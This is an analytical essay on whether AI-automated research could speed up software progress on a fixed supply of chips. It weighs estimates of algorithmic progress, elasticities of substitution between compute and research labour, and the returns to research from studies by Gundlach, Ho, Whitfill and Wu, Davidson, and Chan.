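Even a modest estimate of algorithmic progress is hard to reconcile with the changes in model design. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At tenfold a year, the newer model's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look very different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the innovations themselves to look for the gains that these design changes don't seem to explain.

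They began with a small transformer, the design from 2017 that nearly all language models now use. They changed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components were:

- the activation function, which sets how strongly each unit responds to its input
- the method for keeping track of word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range
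- the optimiser, which adjusts the connection strengths during training
- the schedule that sets how large those adjustments are

Most of these changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for innovations they had not tested: better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total came to about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

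Next they tested whether the gains depend on the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers without the later refinements, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. As compute rose, the two kinds of transformer improved at almost the same rate, so the refinements seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTMs improved more slowly. They needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

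A small difference in these rates has a large effect over a wide range of compute. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−0.08 for an old design and C^−0.10 for a new one, where C is training compute. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.25, so the new design's advantage grows as C^0.25. If the new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 5 in a small experiment, it reduces it by a factor of 50 in a run 10,000 times as large, even without any further new ideas.

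Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that data should grow more slowly than model size, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The switch and the correction, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of it, counted in doublings.

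This makes it hard to separate the contribution of ideas from that of compute. After the transformer was invented, its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because developers kept training larger models. Measuring efficiency gains by date, as Ho and colleagues did, makes that growth look like a steady flow of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10^16 operations, algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law implies for hardware over ten years.

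The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the level that training compute can support. If the algorithms could support a capability of 1,000 and the compute only 150, the model would reach 150, and a further tenfold improvement in the algorithms would change nothing without more compute. In that case, AI systems that automated research and greatly improved algorithms would have to wait for more chips before they saw most of the benefit.

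The evidence for scale-dependence is still fairly weak because it rests largely on one study of very small models. According to Ho, the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10^22 is more than 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their total is sensitive to the exact rate at which LSTMs improve, and that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

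### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the gains credited to algorithms. Developers once trained models on nearly raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite the text, and generate more of it with other models, to suit the tasks they care about. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better use of the same data, so their estimate counts both as algorithmic progress.

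Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better data and better model design separately. They took a publicly known model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, six years of improvement in data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold for model design. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new dataset helped old designs about as much as new ones.

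The result may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so carefully chosen text helps them more than it helps large models, which can take in almost anything. Patel and Han used fairly easy tests and did not study model-generated data or material that companies pay experts to write. The combined gain they found was only 1.57-fold a year, well below Ho and colleagues' estimate, perhaps because many innovations help only at larger scales. Millidge himself sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, now that reinforcement learning has started to work and large laboratories have adopted bigger design changes.

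Some gains credited to better data come from uncounted compute. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count only that 3% and leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore makes some progress from compute look like progress from better software.

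Developers may also run short of good text. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, new internet text will probably appear too slowly for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. But Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training on different datasets and comparing the results. That would make data a promising area for AI systems to work on, though every comparison takes some compute.

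### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. He said this helped at first but then held progress back, and that general methods that could use ever more computation eventually did better. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton identified search and learning as the methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

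Search and learning are themselves ideas, and some ways of learning use compute far better than others, so the essay doesn't imply that only compute matters, as people sometimes think. The LSTM, for example, is a general learning method, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a developer still using it in 2023 would have needed thousands of times as much compute to match the best methods.

Patel and Han add that efficiency is probably the wrong measure of what model research has contributed. As training runs get larger, the adjustments to the network can become unstable, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. Much research has gone into removing these obstacles, which made it possible to use more compute. That benefit hardly shows up in comparisons of small models.

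None of this contradicts Sutton's essay, which criticized building human knowledge into AI systems by hand. He argued mostly that the ideas worth having are those that become more valuable as compute grows. But he explained this pattern by the falling cost of computation, so his essay is a poor guide to what happens once the supply of chips stops growing.

### The forecast that compute growth would break

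*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a CSET paper, concluded that growth in the compute used for record-setting AI models would slow sharply within two to three years at the latest. OpenAI had found that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At constant prices, a single model on that trend would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the whole US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the second date would be delayed only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser expected progress to rely more on algorithms, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on compute.

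The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months did break. That rate means growth of about 11.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 150. In 2020, GPT-3 already used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied.

Yet at fivefold a year, computing power still grows more than 15,000-fold in six years. Developers paid for this growth with budgets that few people expected in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate could not last, but even the slower rate allowed far more growth than their paper suggested.

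It is harder to judge whether algorithms have become more important, as they predicted. If compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency triples, compute accounts for about 59% of the doublings in effective compute. If efficiency instead rises tenfold, as Ho now guesses, compute's share drops to 41%. Estimates of algorithmic progress are therefore too uncertain to show which input contributes more, even without counting the acceleration since late 2025.

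### When only one input grows

Even a precise split would not show how much talent achieved without compute, because it counts only the compute used to train finished models. Researchers also used compute to find and check new methods, and the split counts the resulting gains as algorithmic progress. The omission is large, since about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on things other than final training runs. Even a simple idea can take compute to find. Kaplan and colleagues missed the rule that model size and data should grow equally, partly because they worked with small models.

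Most of the gain in effective compute needed both more computing power and new methods, so the shares also don't show how much progress each would have produced alone. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, developers who scaled up LSTMs and changed nothing else would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match the best 2023 methods. Adopting all the new methods while keeping training runs at 10^16 operations would have raised effective compute only about 20-fold.

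Even the 20-fold figure is based on the assumption that researchers would have made the same discoveries. With no growth in compute after 2012, they might have overlooked the transformer, because a method that does very well at large scale can look ordinary in a small test. They might instead have found methods that suit small computers, which few people looked for while computers kept getting larger. We can't tell from the record what would have happened, because no leading laboratory has had to spend years improving its models on the same chips.

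## Can more research labour make up for a fixed supply of chips?

Economists use models to study this question, and they have long studied a similar one in factories, where an owner can hire workers quickly but needs time to install machines. The extra workers' contribution depends on how much they can do without extra machines.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how readily one input can replace another. Economists usually infer it from how a company changes its mix of inputs when prices change. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and the company then uses 0.5% more compute per researcher, σ is 0.5. If it uses 2% more, σ is 2. Two inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

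Most of the debate about AI research relies on one formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

R = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here R is the effective research input, E is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. When ρ is 1, R is an ordinary weighted average of compute and labour, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. As ρ falls, R gets closer to whichever input is scarcer.

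If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, there is a ceiling on how far extra labour can raise the research input, R. Suppose both inputs equal 1 today, so that R is also 1, and labour then grows without limit. Since ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), that limit is (1/2)^−5, or 32. With ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), it is 2, so unlimited labour could at most double the research input. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more.

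The table shows how research input grows, relative to today, when compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weights.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 32,000 | no ceiling |

A 1,000-fold increase in research labour is plausible. Frontier AI developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems do research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, a single developer will have enough compute for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

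Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks, thinks that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1), and that the exact value in this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the difference, since results at the two ends of his range already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 1,000-fold. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights given to labour and compute, which he sets equal. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 drops from 32 to about 7.6.

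When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = E^γ × L^(1−γ)

Extra labour always helps here, but with diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put γ at about two-thirds for OpenAI. They reason that in competitive markets the exponent on compute equals compute's share of research spending, which they guess is between 59% and 75%. That leaves an exponent of one-third for labour, so 1,000 times the labour gives 10 times the research input, and a million times gives 100. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest a similar split, since its compute for research, training and internal use cost nearly twice as much as its staff. But spending shares equal the exponents only if σ is 1, and we can't tell from the shares whether it is.

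### Borrowing an answer from factories

Lacking a better estimate, people have taken σ from other industries. According to Forethought's paper, Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing to argue that this degree of complementarity would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights, this σ implies that unlimited labour could speed up progress only about sixfold. As Davidson understands it, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times.

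Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a 1,000-fold change is a huge extrapolation. They also mostly measure effects within a year or so, and longer studies find higher values. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses given an unusual mix of inputs gradually invent ways of working that suit it. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. That might be right, but the new way of working would have to need fewer experiments, and whether that is possible is the point in dispute.

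His better objection is that the industrial estimates measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI systems would also become faster and more skilled. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress, asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, making an existing workforce more talented would achieve about as much as unlimited labour would under the manufacturing estimate.

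### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do, the CES formula implies that

ln(E/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is what each of them costs and r is the price of a unit of compute. Plotting compute per employee against relative prices, both as logarithms, should therefore give a line with slope σ. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, a company with a σ of 0.5 will use about three times as much compute per employee, and compute will take a smaller share of its budget. With a σ of 2 it will use 100 times as much, and the share will rise.

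The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This would make compute and labour strong substitutes. As chips became far cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought so much more compute per employee that the share of spending that went to staff fell.

The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu changed what they counted as the compute input. A company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, so they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

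N = xE/T

T is training compute, and x represents how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If they can rely on experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If σ really were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

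The companies' purchases are the same in both cases, and only the price of the input differs. An hour of chip time became cheaper, while an experiment near the frontier became much more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. If the relevant input is chip time, the companies bought much more of it as its price fell, as one would expect if it could replace staff. If the relevant input is frontier experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their money on them as their price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

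The data for the second estimate have a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimate for the same company and year implies that OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research and development compute for each dollar on final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the news report's "training" probably included a lot of experimental work.

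An error in the ratio would be harmless if it were the same for every company and year, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI's ratio shifted towards experiments. If companies put a growing share of their compute into experiments as chips got cheaper, the first estimate of σ would be too low.

The assumption is much more damaging to the second estimate. If E is always a third of T, then N can change only through x, which Whitfill and Wu treat as fixed. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" because they have in effect assumed a constant number of frontier experiments. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, as a control and as the basis for research compute, so although the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, much of that fit is automatic.

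The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only the years from 2020 on are included. Whitfill and Wu also tried adjusting the price of compute and got 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, which implies a ceiling on the gains from extra labour (roughly 300-fold with equal weights). There is a good reason to adjust the price downwards. If better algorithms let researchers learn more from each hour of chip time, compute has become cheaper than rental prices suggest, and the companies' growing use of it is weaker evidence that it can replace staff.

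Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. But the estimates show that the answer depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

### Must ideas be tried at scale?

People who expect a bottleneck point out that researchers have already found many of the easy improvements, so each new one takes more tests. Once AI systems had made those tests as efficient as possible, progress on fixed hardware would slow.

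Some ideas also behave differently in small models than in large ones, as the transformer did. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer trained with a simple older optimiser and large batches of text. They also point out that frontier models may need so much text that developers have to accept some of lower quality, which makes it risky to extrapolate from tests on small datasets.

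On the other side, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve this. Scaling laws are the main example, though they support both sides. Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to predict how performance would improve over a very wide range of compute, and were largely right, but it took larger runs to correct their advice on how much data to use. Small tests seem to be good at predicting how a known method will do with more compute, but worse at identifying which method will work best at a scale nobody has tried, which is more valuable to know.

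In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off improvement in extrapolation does not affect whether progress keeps accelerating. If x rises from 100 to 1,000, the laboratory can run ten times as many informative experiments, but the number is then fixed again. x removes the bottleneck only if it keeps rising, with each generation of AI researchers learning what it needs from smaller tests than the previous generation used.

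Choosing better ideas to test can also save compute, but only up to a limit. A laboratory might now test 100 ideas for each one that works. Researchers with better judgement could reduce that to ten, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will succeed. But even perfect judgement would leave one test for each success, so in this example it could reduce the compute needed by at most a factor of 100.

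Stopping failing experiments early and making better use of idle chips have the same kind of limit. Denain and Wu assume that even the main stage of a training run gets only about 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed. Experiments get less because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Plenty of tireless engineers could recover much of this loss, perhaps getting five or ten times as much useful computation from the same chips. Together, such savings could make research much faster for a while, which may be all a dangerous system needs, but none of them can continue indefinitely.

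A laboratory could also move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. If half of its research chips were running AI researchers, this could at most double the number of experiments. Economists have hardly begun to model that choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which works out when AI labour can replace human labour, leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research.

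Davidson mentions an extreme case in which labour replaces compute because enough AI systems work through an experiment's arithmetic in their own reasoning. He uses it only to show that a strict ceiling can't hold if labour is unlimited. It wouldn't help on fixed hardware, because AI systems run on chips and would need far more chip time to reason through the calculation than to run it directly.

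### What the past rules out

The ratio of compute to researchers has changed enough that we can use history to test the lower values of σ. Training compute for language models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the number of researchers grew far less. Suppose that compute per researcher rose 1,000-fold, and that the two inputs now matter equally. If σ were 0.5, doubling the number of researchers at the start of that period would have raised research input by about 0.05%. It is hard to believe that extra researchers added so little in the years just before the transformer. If σ were 0.83, doubling them would have added 14%, compared with 40% today, which is quite plausible. So this history is evidence against a ceiling of 2, but little evidence against one of 32.

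Companies' spending is also evidence against a low σ. If compute and labour were strong complements, companies would have spent a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper. But Anthropic's spending on compute has grown much faster than its spending on staff.

Someone who believes in the bottleneck can answer both points by saying that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Their number has not grown a thousandfold, and each one has become more expensive, so one would expect a rising share of spending. Davidson replies that this argument also predicts a slowdown in algorithmic progress, which has not happened. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago.

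His reply answers the extreme version, in which σ is zero and the number of experiments alone sets the pace. It is weaker against milder versions, since many more researchers were working by the end of the decade and may have made up for the missing experiments. The worldwide number of experiments may also be the wrong measure, because companies keep many results to themselves. The experiments that matter to OpenAI are mostly its own, and its spending on them has recently grown faster than the cost of its final training runs.

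Chan and colleagues suggest that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, which makes it plausible that ten times as many would speed it up a lot. This is reasonable, since it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out at the level of the people AI companies happen to employ. But under the CES formula, losing researchers can slow research a lot even if adding more would speed it up only a little. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, a tenfold cut in labour makes research 5.5 times slower, while a tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times faster.

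Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would hit a ceiling below a tenfold speed-up in progress, and somewhat implausible that the ceiling would be below thirtyfold. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments and improving every part of the software. This is more a judgement about the ceiling than evidence of where it lies, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low one.

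He also argues that the CES formula is too pessimistic because, in the formula, a shortage of one input can stop all progress, whereas researchers need only one approach that works. They could improve the tools around a model, for example, if testing new designs took too many chips. This argument has some merit, because some improvements take little compute to check. An engineer can time a new piece of code within minutes, but has to train models to find out whether a new network design is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI systems to help most where checking takes little compute.

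But progress along an easy route can stall. Suppose the compute a model uses divides into two equal parts, and AI systems can reduce only one of them. Even if they eliminate that part, the total falls only by half. Some gains also have natural limits. Code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. The easy routes would be enough only if they led all the way to much more capable AI systems.

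Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. The estimate reflects both how much a fixed supply of chips would slow research and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### When better software makes experiments cheaper

So far the supply of experiments has been taken as fixed, or as growing only through the kinds of savings just described. But when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Davidson says this completely undermines the usual argument for a bottleneck, which assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

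His point changes the conditions for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model. They write the improvement in algorithms as

dA/dt = θA^φ R^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, R is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how progress so far affects the search for new ideas. If it is below 1, each further proportional improvement takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time get in each other's way.

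An explosion here means that the growth rate of A keeps rising as A rises. Suppose AI systems do the research and their number grows in proportion to A. If σ is above 1, R eventually grows in proportion to A as well, so dA/dt grows as A^(φ+λ). The condition for an explosion is then φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to returns to research above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, R grows only as A^(1−γ), so the condition is stricter, φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.

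If σ is below 1, R stops growing at its ceiling. An explosion then requires φ > 1, meaning that new ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

If better algorithms also multiply the number of experiments, both inputs double whenever A doubles. Doubling both inputs doubles R in the CES formula, whatever σ is, so the condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1, even if compute and labour are perfect complements. With φ = 0.3 and λ = 1, for example, the sum is 1.3, so there would be an explosion. There would be none with these values if the number of experiments were fixed.

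More efficient algorithms don't let a laboratory run more experiments if those experiments have to grow with frontier models. Suppose a laboratory always spends three months and all its training chips on its newest model, and tests ideas at 1% of that model's size. After algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips produce a better model in the same three months. A test at 1% of the new model's size still takes 1% of the same chips, so the laboratory can run no more tests than before. In the formula for N, the efficiency gain multiplies both E and T and cancels out. Chan and colleagues write that better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they make research and training more efficient in the same proportion.

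In an intermediate case, x improves along with the algorithms, so the number of useful experiments grows as A^δ, with δ between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments are the scarcer input and R eventually grows as A^δ, so the condition becomes φ + δλ > 1. With φ = 0.3 and λ = 1, δ would have to be above 0.7. Each time algorithms became twice as good, researchers would have to get by with experiments about 40% smaller, relative to the frontier, than before. Nobody has measured δ, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments need to grow with frontier models at all.

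A laboratory could also stop building larger models for a while. It would keep its AI researchers at one level of capability and look for ways to train and run models of that level with less compute. Each improvement would let it run more experiments and more AI researchers on the same chips. The cost of running a model at a given level seems to have fallen faster than the cost of training one, though not only because of better algorithms. Since most experiments involve training, the number of AI researchers would probably grow faster than the number of experiments they could run. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input would eventually limit the rate of progress.

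The laboratory would gain a very large workforce this way, but its researchers would be no more capable than the ones it started with. To get smarter researchers, it would still have to train a more capable model, and the existing researchers would again have to find out which ideas work at a scale they had not yet tried.

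## Would self-improvement speed up or fade if the hardware stayed fixed?

When AI systems do research on a fixed stock of chips, each improvement in software gives the laboratory more or better research labour. But each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Progress speeds up if research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and fades if it doesn't.

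Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. A laboratory starts with one of them, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even as the workforce doubles. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would fit into eight months. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

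### The returns to research

The growth equation in Whitfill and Wu's model describes the same race. With 1 − β in place of φ, it reads:

dA/dt = θA^(1−β) R^λ

A is again software quality, and R is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once.

If AI systems do all the research and their effective number grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so the condition φ + λ > 1 becomes λ > β. The returns to research are the ratio of the two:

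r = λ/β

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, stays exponential when r is 1, and fades when r is below 1. r is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, so researchers can estimate it from years when people did all the work. In the example with the papers, r is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

No value above 1 can last forever, since there must be a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. They expect the first AI systems that can automate AI research to need far more computation in training than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

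### Estimates from past research

The most widely cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article. They compared algorithmic progress in three fields with the growth of academic publishing in each, as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, is too wide to favour either outcome.

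Eth and Davidson's own range is 1 to 4. They start with estimates for particular kinds of software, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They then allow up to a doubling for improvements made after the main training run, and up to another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Both adjustments are largely guesswork, as is their later halving of the range to 0.5–2 because the hardware would be fixed.

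The number of published papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models use several ideas from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the research that produced them. Chan and colleagues point out that this omission could bias r in either direction, depending on whether the omitted fields grew faster or slower than those Ho and Whitfill counted.

The growth of compute is a more serious problem because it makes the estimates of r too high for the fixed-hardware case. Some of the gains credited to researchers, such as the transformer's, needed larger training runs and would be smaller without them. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use. They also treat a better model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant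 one.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers. If efficiency has grown steadily, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They took OpenAI's compute spending and staff from 2022 to 2025, which grew about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year, and gave compute a weight of about two-thirds. With efficiency rising threefold a year, and all growth rates in natural logarithms, this gives

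r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate of r is just below the threshold, but it depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho's more recent guess of tenfold a year would raise r to about 2.

### One set of estimates, two opposite answers

All these values describe what happens when research effort as a whole doubles. If the hardware is fixed, AI systems can multiply only the labour. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with an exponent of two-thirds on compute, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This cuts r to a third, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Every central estimate is then below 1, so self-improvement fades. Only the top of the interval for language models, at 1.07, stays above 1.

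Chan and colleagues reach the opposite result from the same estimates. They average the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and leave out any limit from compute or data. The growth rate then rises as A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. Progress is ten times as fast as today after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

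4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software would be about 500 times better, and a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The same series reaches infinite quality after about 19 months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

These answers differ because they treat compute differently. If we put labour's exponent of one-third into Chan and colleagues' calculation and change nothing else, each doubling takes 46% longer than the last, so seventeen months bring fewer than three doublings. Today's pace would bring nearly four in the same time, because laboratories keep adding chips.

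The two calculations cover the extremes, in which the number of useful experiments either never grows or doubles whenever software quality doubles. Each estimate of r has a break-even point between these extremes, which the table gives for a compute exponent of two-thirds.

| Basis of the estimate | r with no compute limit | r with experiments fixed | Extra experiments needed per doubling of software quality for r to reach 1 |
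|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.63 | 23% |
| Average used by Chan and colleagues | 1.39 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 | 61% |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 | not reachable |

These thresholds look modest, but if experiments have to grow with frontier models, their number will not rise at all.

The 17-month figure has other weak points. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. The result also scales with the length of the first doubling, so using Ho and colleagues' older estimate of eight months would raise it from 17 months to about 30.

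### A process that fades can still start fast

Chan and colleagues' calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress and leaves out the jump that would come when millions of AI researchers joined a few thousand human ones.

This jump may matter more than r in the first year. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 at once, which raises research effort tenfold if labour has an exponent of one-third. If λ is 1, software quality then doubles in about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Suppose also that r is 1.39 before the compute correction, so the process fades, with each doubling taking about 31% longer than the last. Progress still takes about 13 months to slow to today's pace. By then software quality has doubled more than eight times, which would take about three years at the current rate. If λ is 0.5, the same gain takes 21 months.

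Eth and Davidson make a similar point with an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes severe. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

So a value of r below 1 is weak reassurance. It limits how far software can improve on fixed hardware, but the first part of the process could still take AI systems well past their starting level. The jump would be smaller if σ were below 1, or if the first automated researchers needed a great deal of computation to run. Eth and Davidson think these systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought.

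### Training time and delays between rounds

A better training method improves the AI workforce only after someone has used it to train a model. Chan and colleagues say frontier training runs can take three months or more. In their 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months. If the AI workforce instead improves only once every three months, when a new model is ready, the same inputs produce a 500-fold gain in about 27 months.

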